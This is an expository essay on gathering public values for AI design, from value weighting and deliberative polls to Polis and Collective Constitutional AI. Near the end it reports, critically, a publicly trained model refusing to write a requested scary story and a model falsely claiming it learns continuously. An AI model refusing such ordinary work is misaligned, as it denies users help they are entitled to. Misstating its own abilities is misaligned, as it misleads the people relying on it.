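Ziegfeld and colleagues didn't turn the gameboard into a mathematical model, and they list that step as an open question. The formula above only restates what the participants agreed. It leaves out Aerial's central number, the estimated chance of a flare-up, because the gameboard had no scale for it. Nobody settled how high that chance must be before the app sends someone to a doctor. The researchers also warn that the effects of advice can change over time. Care at home may increase a patient's autonomy at first but later leave them feeling unsupported,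 and a rule based only on today's levels would miss that.

A sensible next step would be to try the rule on past patients' records. Participants could then see how many people it would have referred and decide whether they still wanted it.

### Asking for weights

A team that does want a weighted sum needs weights, and a position on an arrow gives only rough ones. In the Best-Worst Method, people give numbers instead. *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* (van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues, 2019) tests the method on values using the case of smart electricity meters, which the Netherlands introduced years late after objections about privacy and other issues.

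Each person picks the most important value (the "best") and the least important (the "worst") from a list. They then rate how much more important the best is than each of the others, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Finally, they rate how much more important each remaining value is than the worst, using the same scale. With nine values, this takes 15 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 36.

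A program then looks for weights that fit the answers. Call the weight of the best value w_B, that of the worst w_W and that of any other value w_j. If the person rated the best as s_Bj times as important as value j, and value j as s_jW times as important as the worst, the program makes the largest of these differences as small as possible:

|w_B − s_Bj × w_j| and |w_j − s_jW × w_W|

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose a nurse rates well-being as twice as important as autonomy and 8 times as important as pressure on healthcare, and autonomy as 4 times as important as pressure on healthcare. Weights of 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13 fit these answers perfectly. If she had said 6 instead of 4, no weights would fit perfectly, and the gap between her answers and the closest fit would measure how inconsistent she was.

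Ten experts on smart meters and electricity grids did this exercise while imagining what the general public would think. They gave privacy the highest average weight for household acceptance, 0.157, and a fair distribution of costs and benefits the lowest, 0.048. The experts' answers were highly consistent, meaning that they seldom contradicted themselves, but they could still all have been wrong about households. Van de Kaa and colleagues call their result "the first hard evidence" that guaranteeing privacy matters for acceptance. They also describe the study, more fairly, as a proof of concept that isn't meant to recommend policy.

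The method does not let people refuse a trade-off. Weighting values implies that enough of one can make up for the loss of another, but people consider some trade-offs taboo. Van de Kaa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest first removing every option that falls below a minimum on a protected value, then weighing the rest. The Aerial group did something similar when it let a single severe problem decide the advice.

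The weights also don't set levels. A designer who knows that well-being has a weight of 8/13 still needs something like the chips to decide how breathless a patient should be before the app refers them.

### Inferring weights from choices

Another approach is to infer the weights from the choices people make. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried this for kidney exchanges. In an exchange, a patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such patient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie for the most, and the researchers wanted to break these ties according to people's values.

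Researchers first asked 100 people online which characteristics of patients a policy for allocating kidneys should take into account, and which it shouldn't. Age came first, with 80 people for and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers kept these three and dropped the next, whether the patient has dependants, because only 18 people had proposed it. But people answering an open question only mention what comes to mind, and the survey had given age as an example. In earlier studies cited in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people considered dependants and criminal records morally relevant.

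Another 289 people then chose between invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other health problems or skin cancer in remission. Everyone judged all 28 possible pairs of these eight patients. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of their comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 6.4%.

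To turn these choices into scores, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. Here it has a simpler form. If patients i and j have scores p_i and p_j, the probability that someone chooses i is

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is the earlier formula with p = e^r. Freedman and colleagues illustrate it with three patients, a, b and c. Out of 100 people, 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. With a's score set to 1.00, the best fit gives b 0.57 and c 0.40. The formula then predicts 64%, 71% and 59%, which is close to the actual choices but not exact, because two adjustable scores have to fit three results.

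In a simulated exchange, patients of the most favoured kind got a match nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured kind. Nearly all of this difference came from pairs with hard-to-match blood types, and the overall share of matched pairs stayed at about 62%. The researchers used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked anyone whether, say, two patients of one kind should come before three of another. Many applications of such scores would benefit from limiting them to the kinds of comparisons people were asked about.

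The favourite patient scored 1.00 and the runner-up 0.24, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make saving the first more than four times as important. A score reflects how many people choose a patient, and people can agree almost unanimously about something that matters only slightly to each of them. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, from 1.000 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed. The order of the scores therefore determined nearly all of the result in the kidney exchange, whereas it had no effect under the Aerial group's rule. It makes sense to choose the decision rule, at least provisionally, before spending people's time on measuring importance.

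Like the ratings used to train chatbots, people's choices about whether a light or heavy drinker should get a kidney don't record their reasons. If doctors found that drinking before diagnosis made no difference to how long a transplanted kidney lasts, some people who favoured the light drinker would probably change their minds, but those who blame heavy drinkers for their illness might not.

The choices may also be unstable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes an experiment that repeated some kidney comparisons over ten sessions. Because of the instability they found, the researchers warn that an AI tool built on such answers could depart from people's moral values. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' study spent an average of seven minutes on the whole survey, or at most 15 seconds per life-and-death choice. The researchers call that study a proof of concept and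 would want patients, donors and surgeons involved in a real one.

### When choices and reasons disagree

Asking for reasons as well as choices can avoid some of this loss, but the two may conflict. In 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. They divided 100 points among six options and could explain each choice in writing. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) used the answers to estimate how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

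Their simplest method uses only the points. A table lists which values are relevant to each option, and a value's score is the total points a person gave to the options it is relevant to. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it scored 100 for everyone and came first, or joint first, however they divided their points.

When the reasons people give for their choices conflict with the points they assign, Siebert and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deliberating. If a participant explains a choice with a value that their points ranked low, the researchers assume that any higher-ranked value the participant didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. They stop counting those values toward that option and recalculate the ranking.

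In an invented example using the table from the follow-up by Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, a participant gives 70 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. Cost-effectiveness and nature then score 100 each, while self-determination, leadership and cooperation score 70 each. But she explains the 70 points only by saying that residents should make their own decisions, which is self-determination. The method therefore removes cost-effectiveness and nature from that option, and both fall to 30. The other three values now tie for first place, and a further rule breaks ties in favour of a value the person mentioned, so self-determination moves from joint last to first.

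Two evaluators read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a combination of methods that used the explanations matched their judgments 3.31 times as well as the points alone. The points-only method was easy to beat because it ranked cost-effectiveness first for everyone. The evaluators had also read the explanations, so they were likely to favour methods that used them too. They agreed on only 45% of the 269 comparisons that both judged, and nobody asked the participants themselves which value mattered more to them.

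Giving priority to reasons has its own drawback, because it treats a value that someone doesn't mention as one that didn't matter. The woman with 70 points may have thought it too obvious to say that energy should be affordable. People may also write down the reason that sounds best. And 500 of the 1,376 participants gave no explanation, so the method can use only their points.

Liscio and colleagues point out that a person's choices and reasons can appear to conflict because a program misread the explanation, or because the two really do differ. They would have the system ask the participants with the largest conflicts whether it had understood them correctly. Their test used human annotators' existing labels in place of participants' answers, and choosing people this way did not do substantially better than standard ways of deciding whose texts to check first. Nobody has yet tried telling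 a resident that her points and her reasons disagree and letting her change either one.

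## Deliberation and the measurement of agreement

The residents of Súdwest-Fryslân divided their 100 points alone. In a deliberation, they would have had to answer neighbours who divided the points differently. After a deliberation, someone has to work out what the group agrees on, and the result can depend on the method of counting.

### A citizens' jury, step by step

A mini-public is a small group that deliberates on behalf of a larger population. Organisers usually pick its members by stratified lottery. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* explains that the names "assembly", "jury", "panel" and "council" vary with size and country. It also reproduces an OECD count of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023. DemocracyNext promotes these assemblies, and although the count is evidence that they are popular, it doesn't measure whether they work.

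Suppose a regional health service wants a jury of 24 people to consider the health app. It first writes the question, which gives it a lot of control. If it asks when the app should send someone to a doctor, the jurors can argue about thresholds but have no obvious place to say that clinics shouldn't use the app. Asking "Should our clinics use this app, and if so, on what conditions?" leaves room for both discussions.

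The organisers then post invitations to 10,000 random addresses. Perhaps 400 people volunteer, of whom 300 have a university degree, although only half of the region's adults do. A plain lottery would give graduates about 18 of the 24 seats. In a stratified lottery, the organisers draw 12 people from the 300 graduates and 12 from the 100 others, while also balancing age, sex and district. This corrects for education, but not for whatever led these 400 people to volunteer. Someone who expects a publicity exercise for the app probably hasn't replied. The organisers can ask volunteers what they think of AI and balance that too, but this only helps if some sceptics have volunteered.

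Over several days the jurors hear witnesses, perhaps an emergency doctor, the developer, a critic of the developer and someone who has been through a manic episode. Whoever picks the witnesses can steer the jury even if every witness is truthful. Careful organisers therefore ask people with opposing interests to approve the list, and let the jurors call their own witnesses. Between hearings, the jurors talk in small groups with a facilitator, who makes sure everyone gets to speak and is supposed to stay out of the argument.

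The jurors then draft recommendations in their own words. This avoids a weakness of the value workshops, where the facilitator often chose the word for a value. The small groups amend one another's drafts, and everyone votes on the final wording, which often needs more than a bare majority to pass.

Jurors who lose the vote can write a minority statement. Suppose 19 jurors accept the app with a threshold of 5%, and five don't want clinics to use it at all. The health service can't tell from the count alone what to do about the five. If they write that managers will use the app as an excuse to close the telephone line, the service can promise to keep the line open, or explain why it won't.

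### Deliberative polls on AI

Twenty-four people are too few to estimate what the public would think. Even if they were a perfect random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

A deliberative poll uses a larger sample and asks for individual opinions instead of a joint verdict. James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s, according to the outlet Democracy Technologies. A random sample fills in a questionnaire, studies and discusses the subject, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers it both times without deliberating. If support for a proposal rises by 13 points among participants and by 3 among the controls, the organisers attribute 10 points to the deliberation. Participants don't have to agree with each other, and others in the group can't see their answers. However, they can only rate proposals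 that the organisers wrote.

Fishkin now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run a series of these polls on AI, several with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The figures below come from *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, *People Shaping AI*, the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* of April 2024, its analysis of April 2025 and its 2026 report on wearable devices.

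| Date | Subject | Partners | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | Meta | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US |
| October 2024 | AI agents | Meta | nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| October 2025 | Colorado's law on automated decisions | none listed | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado |
| November 2025 | AI agents | Meta, Microsoft and four other companies | 503 in India and the US |
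| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | Meta | 319 in the US |

The lab has announced another industry forum for 2026. The samples differ considerably in the conclusions they can support. The 2024 forum had a control group of 1,033, but the lab treats it as five separate national deliberations. The Colorado sample, with 52 participants and 67 controls, was big enough to detect only large changes of opinion.

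In the forum on wearables, an advisory committee checked the briefing materials, and software moderated the video discussions by managing the speaker queue, nudging quiet people to talk and stepping in when someone was rude. In the sample, 57.9% spent no time using AI tools for work or school, so it included many people whom a company wouldn't hear from through feedback on its AI products.

After deliberating, 85.5% of participants wanted AI glasses to record only when the wearer told them to, up from 72.5%. Opposition to glasses that decide when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. About half of that rise matches a fall in "don't know" answers, so some people were forming an opinion for the first time.

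The share that wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public also rose, from 31.6% to 38.9%. "Don't know" answers fell by about as much, while opposition fell by only 2.4 points. The average rating rose from 4.05 to 4.25, a difference that chance could easily explain. The percentages in favour, read alone, therefore overstate how many minds the forum changed.

Participants rated each proposal separately, so they could support several that are hard to combine. For public places, 67.9% wanted people to decide for themselves how to use the glasses, while 64.5% opposed having no rules. These views are compatible, since people might follow social norms, but a designer still doesn't know whether a stranger on a bus may stop a recording, a rule that a jury would have had to write. All three proposals about recording were based on the assumption that people would wear the glasses.

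### Polis: mapping opinions from short votes

*Habermolt*, a 2026 paper on AI and deliberation, mentions Fishkin's trilemma among participation, quality and equality. Juries and deliberative polls provide some quality and equality, but they leave out nearly everyone. The state platform Engaged California has tried to ease the trilemma by combining methods. For its 2026 deliberation on AI and the economy, it planned a survey open to all Californians, followed by video discussions among a random sample. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece whose author writes as one of the organisers, describes this plan.

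Polis, open-source software from 2012, goes further towards mass participation. The convener writes some opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's. Taiwan used Polis when working out how to regulate Uber, and Anthropic used it to collect principles for a language model.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Polis software finds groups of like-minded people. The software puts the votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where 1 means agree, −1 disagree and 0 pass. Most people never see most statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

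The next step reduces the columns to two dimensions. If people who want early warnings usually also want the app to call a relative, those two columns contain much the same information, so one axis can represent both. Principal component analysis finds the two axes along which the votes vary most, and these form a map on which people who vote alike are close together. A clustering method then divides the people on the map into two, three, four or five groups. The software picks the number of groups that best keeps people close to their own group and far from the others.

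Polis can then give each statement a score for group-informed consensus, which is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. If A_g is the number of agreeing votes in group g and N_g the number of all votes there, including passes, the score is the product over all groups:

C = ∏ (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2)

Small and colleagues call this "group-aware consensus". *Group Informed Consensus*, by The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, derives the same formula. The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted a neutral value of one half. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) instead uses the name for opinions that are likely to win approval both inside and outside any given group.

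In this invented example, a group of 100 and a group of 40 vote on two statements about the health app.

| Statement | Agree, of 100 | Agree, of 40 | Agree, of all 140 | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app should warn early, even if many warnings are needless | 80 | 20 | 71.4% | 81/102 × 21/42 ≈ 0.40 |
| Users should be able to switch warnings off | 70 | 28 | 70.0% | 71/102 × 29/42 ≈ 0.48 |

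Early warnings get the most agreement overall because the larger group strongly supports them, but the off switch scores best on consensus because about 70% of each group accepts it. Polis protects minorities by giving the two groups equal weight, so each member of the smaller group has more influence on the score. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement, so a statement people don't understand scores as low as one they dislike.

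Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable, because each extra group multiplies the score by a number below 1. Agreement of 80% in each group gives a score of about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

### How the groups change the result

The score protects only the groups that the software finds. Suppose 12 of the 100 have a relative whose emergency went unnoticed. All 12 reject the off switch because someone in the sleepless woman's state would use it, and nine of them want early warnings. If the software puts these 12 in a group of their own and all votes stay the same, the off switch scores 71/90 × 1/14 × 29/42, or about 0.04. Early warnings score 72/90 × 10/14 × 21/42, or about 0.29, and win.

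The Computational Democracy Project intends a small, united group to be able to greatly lower a statement's score. It warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, so it matters whether the software finds the right ones. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations. The software had reported only two groups in 85 of the 114 that had a recorded number of groups. When Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes, it matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine.

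The difference arises because Polis updates its map as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result. Gelauff doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct. But if earlier results can determine whether 12 worried relatives count as a group, a convener shouldn't present the groups as a finding about the public. He recommends that conveners run their own analysis after voting closes, which takes little effort. They should also check whether the top statements still rank highest with a different number of groups.

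The software also selects which statements people see. It favours statements that are new, that separate people on the map or that have won agreement. Other things being equal, after ten votes a statement that everyone accepted has 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected. This saves participants' time, but if the first ten voters dislike an objection, the people who share it may never see it. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using that period to find out how much difference the weighting makes.

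Conveners can also influence the results by rejecting statements that participants submit. They rejected about 45% of the statements in Gelauff's collection, although the share was much lower in the typical conversation. Some of the rejected statements were presumably spam or duplicates, but a developer that runs a conversation about its own product can also remove a statement that nobody should build it.

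The typical participant in these conversations voted for about four minutes, and only 8.5% came back for a second session. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that people have asked whether Polis surveys a population or builds consensus. When participants neither see evidence nor exchange reasons, Polis is closer to a survey in which the respondents help write the questions. Such a survey can still be a good way to prepare for a deliberation. Gelauff describes how Austria's 2022 climate assembly took input from five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants, which let it hear from far more people than could attend.

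### Collective dialogues and bridging

In a collective dialogue, participants answer an open question, such as "What should the app do when it suspects an emergency?", in their own words. Each then votes on a small selection of other people's answers. A statistical model predicts how they would have voted on the rest, and the organisers rank the answers. As in Polis, participants write what they vote on, but everyone answers the same question at the start, so the organisers don't depend on the few who would volunteer a statement.

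Bridging-based ranking places answers that win support across different groups above answers that are merely popular. The groups may emerge from the votes, as in Polis, or the organisers may define them in advance, for example by age or country. Groups defined in advance can't disappear in clustering. But if the organisers ask about age and sex and not about trust in AI, the ranking won't protect people who distrust AI, who may be a minority in every age group.

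A common version ranks each answer by its support in the group that supports it least. In the example with two groups, early warnings score 50% and the off switch scores 70%, so the off switch wins, as it does under Polis. The two methods can also pick different winners. Suppose one answer has the support of 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, while another has 65% in both. Ignoring the small correction for low numbers, the product ranks the first answer higher, by 0.57 to 0.42, while the minimum ranks the second higher, by 65% to 60%.

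Here the product seems more sensible, because the first group gains 30 points and the second loses only five. The minimum makes more sense if the second group is the people a mistake would harm. The minimum resembles the rule for the lung-disease app, in which one serious problem was enough to decide the advice, while the product lets a large gain for one group make up for a small loss to another. So "bridging" can refer to different calculations, and choosing between them is a value judgment.

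Predicted votes add some uncertainty, especially for small groups, because the model has few of their votes to learn from. The published figures often don't use bridging. For example, the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs the Global Dialogues series, reports in *Democracy and AI* that 58% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. An overall figure like that could come from countries that are all near 58%, or from some at 85% and others at 30%.

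### The Habermas Machine

Polis and collective dialogues select from statements that people have already written, but a language model can write new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this, called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement by giving reasons.

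The members of a small group each write an opinion on a social or political question. A language model drafts several possible group statements from these opinions. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising ones. The members rank the selected drafts and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members choose among them.

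The study's 5,734 participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance. But even a machine that only equalled human mediators would be useful if it could serve thousands of groups at once.

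Groups were also less divided after using the machine, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not. This suggests that the drafting and revising had an effect beyond hearing what others think. But it doesn't show whether people found a better position or gave way to a well-written paragraph. Researchers could test this by asking them again a month later, or by giving them a new case that the statement applies to.

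According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the critiques raised approval even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort people had put in. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional share. This may reassure someone who fears that the machine will suppress dissent, but it also means that people can't assume the final text reflects how many of them held each opinion. The team that built the machine produced these results, so an independent replication would be valuable.

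*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) objects that the participants never interact directly. Nobody has to look at the person whose proposal they are rejecting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Losing direct contact matters more in some cases than in others. A patient who finds it hard to speak in front of doctors may prefer to write to a machine, but doctors may learn more from hearing her than from reading a summary.

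*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses a deeper objection from Volpe, who says Habermas never argued that people should organise deliberation so that it ends in consensus. Volpe argues that a system that searches for the statement most people will endorse may work against their freedom to reason for themselves. A partial reply is that the group can argue about the draft, and could also ask the machine for the best statement of each side. But the reward model gives higher scores to drafts that people will endorse, so anyone who wants the disagreement stated clearly would have to change what the system optimises.

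*Habermolt* addresses a different problem, which is that people still have to read, write and come back. It explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives. This would save people a lot of effort, but they would have much less contact with other people's reasons, and so little occasion to change their minds.

### What agreement can't settle

Agreement is often easy to get. Gelauff found that 81.7% of the Polis statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. But agreement on a statement as vague as "respect autonomy" does little to specify how a system should behave. One useful test is whether others could tell if a developer had broken the rule, as they could with "The app must not contact a relative without the patient's permission".

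Conveners can make vagueness less likely by starting with statements that contain a trade-off. In Gelauff's collection, conveners' opening statements already drew more disagreement than participants' statements (29.4% of votes compared with 17.0%). Statements that divide people also help designers by identifying the choices that someone still has to make.

Specific statements can have majority support and still conflict. Suppose people vote on three demands:

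- The app should miss almost no emergencies.
- It should send hardly anyone to a doctor needlessly.
- It should collect no more data than it does now.

Suppose an app can meet any two of three demands but not all three. A third of the participants give up the first demand, another third give up the second, and the rest give up the third. Each person's position is consistent, but two thirds of participants support each demand, so the majority positions can't all be met. Group-informed consensus doesn't help if every opinion group splits in the same way. A team that turns the winning statements into a list of principles will then give its model contradictory instructions.

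Asking people to rank the options creates a different problem. Suppose the 24 jurors must decide whether the app should first alert a relative, alert a doctor or tell only the patient, and they split into three camps of eight:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 jurors | relative | doctor | patient only |
| 8 jurors | doctor | patient only | relative |
| 8 jurors | patient only | relative | doctor |

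The jury prefers "relative" to "doctor", "doctor" to "patient only", and "patient only" to "relative", each by 16 votes to 8, so every option loses to another. If the chair first puts "relative" against "doctor" and then the winner against "patient only", "patient only" wins. If the chair starts with "doctor" against "patient only", "relative" wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever voting rule can remove this kind of difficulty altogether. His theorem applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these demands:

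- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

The theorem doesn't apply to Polis or rating scales because they don't start from rankings. They can still produce a list of demands that can't all be met, as the three demands on the app show.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem, because the theorem covers every possible set of rankings and many real disagreements have more structure. The threshold for sending someone to a doctor is a number, and a juror who wants 5% will usually prefer 8% to 20%. When everybody prefers numbers closer to their own, the middle juror's choice can't lose a majority vote against any other. If nine jurors want 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20%, that choice is 5%. Discussion may help by getting people to see that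 they disagree along a single scale, even if they never agree on a point on it.

When no such line exists, it may be better to choose a set of statements than a single winner. *Habermolt* points to work by Fish and colleagues (2025) on choosing sets that represent people's opinions in proportion. With seven statements for 140 people, for instance, a bloc of 20 who share a view could expect one of the seven. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis. A proportional set is a good basis for a jury's discussion or a designer's list of objections. But the app can have only one default threshold, so somebody has to choose it, and the four jurors who wanted a higher one should get their minority statement.

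## Training a language model on publicly chosen principles

If a citizens' jury writes that a health app should "warn early", a doctor who is unsure what this means can ask a juror, but a language model has to apply a written principle in millions of conversations without being able to ask. Someone therefore has to edit what people say into principles that a model can use, and these edits affect how the model behaves.

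In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) carried out the whole process, from recruiting members of the public to testing a finished model. They worked at the Collective Intelligence Project and at Anthropic, which develops Claude. As far as they know, they were the first to train a language model on publicly chosen principles. For comparison, they trained a second model on the constitution Anthropic was already using for Claude.

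### Collecting the statements

The team defined the public as adults in the United States, partly because several team members lived there. A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 people that matched this population in age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools didn't allow the team to match by race.

Many people submitted spam in pilots, so Huang and colleagues invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. They assumed that this wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest than reading about generative AI and discussing it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the average American.

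Participants voted on statements in Polis and had to vote on 30 before they could add their own. The team wrote 21 opening statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The team kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant.

Deciding which statements were irrelevant took more judgement than removing spam. The team rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a chatbot that ability. The statement was still a clear demand about the product, though, and no other part of the process could deal with it.

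Huang and colleagues think their 21 opening statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, because there were 275 statements in the end. However, at least nine of the 21 reached the final constitution, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine were among the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted for these statements and might have suggested the same things unprompted, but some of the similarity between the two constitutions came from the team.

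### Turning votes into principles

Polis divided the voters into two opinion groups, and the team ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. The paper reports that the groups had 708 and 386 members, which is 92 more in total than the number of people who took part, and doesn't explain the difference.

To decide how many statements to keep, the team counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and went down the public ranking until it also had 95. The last statement included had a score of 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group. Matching the number of ideas made the two models easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would go wrong. But it also meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how much agreement a public statement needed. If Anthropic's constitution had contained only 60 ideas, the cutoff score would have been higher.

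Three team members then merged statements they thought expressed the same idea. In this kind of training, a model judges each pair of answers by a principle drawn from the list, so repeating an idea gives it more weight. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. The team removed the public's repetitions because participants may have submitted similar ideas without seeing the earlier ones. Merging them was reasonable, but it leaves a principle about being "more convenient" with the same weight as one about torture, and nobody asked the participants which principles mattered most.

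Finally, the team reworded every statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Two answers can both be respectful enough to satisfy the original statement, but the new wording requires choosing the more respectful one. Another principle became "Choose the response that is least scary." When someone asked the trained model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The people who voted for the principle probably didn't want to ban horror stories.

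Huang and colleagues didn't specify how to resolve conflicts between principles, leaving the trade-offs to the model. For example, one principle favours answers that go along with the conversation "without filter", while another discourages help with unlawful acts. The researchers acknowledge that such trade-offs need much more human input.

### How the two models differed

The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58. Team members labelled each principle by topic and judged that roughly half of the concepts overlapped. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. They also more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

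Some of the differences would matter to the sleepless woman. Anthropic's constitution discouraged medical advice. The public constitution had no such principle, but it included one favoring the response "most likely to promote good mental health". Neither constitution specified when the app should send her to a doctor.

The two models' training differed only in their constitutions. Human raters compared them with each other and with an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2. The team set Claude Instant 1.2's Elo rating (a score calculated from head-to-head choices) at 0.

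| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were equivalent on the first three measures, but the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored higher on harmlessness, by a margin just large enough to be statistically significant. This lead of 22 points was small and means that raters would prefer the leading model about 53% of the time. The paper's abstract describes the models as equivalent on all four measures, which is inaccurate for harmlessness.

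A test of social bias measured whether the models fell back on stereotypes when they weren't given enough information to answer a question. The public model showed less bias than the other model in all nine social dimensions tested. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, possibly because of the public's principle on accessibility. But the team trained only one model on each constitution, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary if it repeated the training.

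In a test based on opinion surveys, neither model leaned further left or right than the other. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the other model's, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. A model trained on the public's principles can therefore give answers that are less like the public's, and people who ask for impartiality may well want that.

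Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the models followed their constitutions. They instead give example responses to prompts they wrote to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence, while the other said it had no view. This difference fits the public's emphasis on facts.

Other examples are less convincing. The team asked the public model whether it agreed with its own principle of not giving information without high confidence. It answered yes, but added that withholding information when confidence is lower could limit transparency, which is nearly the opposite of the principle. When the team asked whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was designed to learn continuously. The team counts this as a match for a principle about learning from mistakes. But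 the constitution hadn't given the model that ability, so the principle may have trained it to make a misleading claim. The team should perhaps have rejected this principle too, by the standard it used to exclude "The AI should report illegal activity".

### The wording of a principle

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how a principle's wording affects its fit with people's choices. They collected 185 principles, some from the public statements in Huang and colleagues' study. They then took 1,800 conversations in which people had already preferred one of two answers. They had a language model choose between the same answers according to each principle, and measured how often its choices matched the people's.

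Positive wording, such as "most reliable", matched people's choices better than negative wording, such as "least unreliable". Principles about behaviour also matched them better than principles about character traits. After training, however, models followed negative principles well but positive ones poorly. This may be because it is easier to tell whether an answer contains an insult than whether it is as wise as possible. If so, the positive wording that the public favoured may be harder to train on.

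The first result partly depends on the language model that made the choices, which was fairly small and may have handled some wordings better than others. Kyrychenko and colleagues also used a statistical method to cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15, and the model trained on those 15 still did well on safety tests. This is useful to a developer, but a consultation that ended this way would leave most of the participants' principles out of the training, and the participants should at least be told.

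Better wording can't anticipate every case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge, who learns what a rule means partly from how earlier judges applied it. Members of the public could similarly decide a few cases for each principle. Someone who saw the refusal to write a horror story could say whether "scary" was meant to cover fiction. Huang and colleagues also suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour. Deciding cases would take much longer than voting on one-line statements, but researchers would have to guess less about what participants meant.

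### Collecting wiser values or reasons

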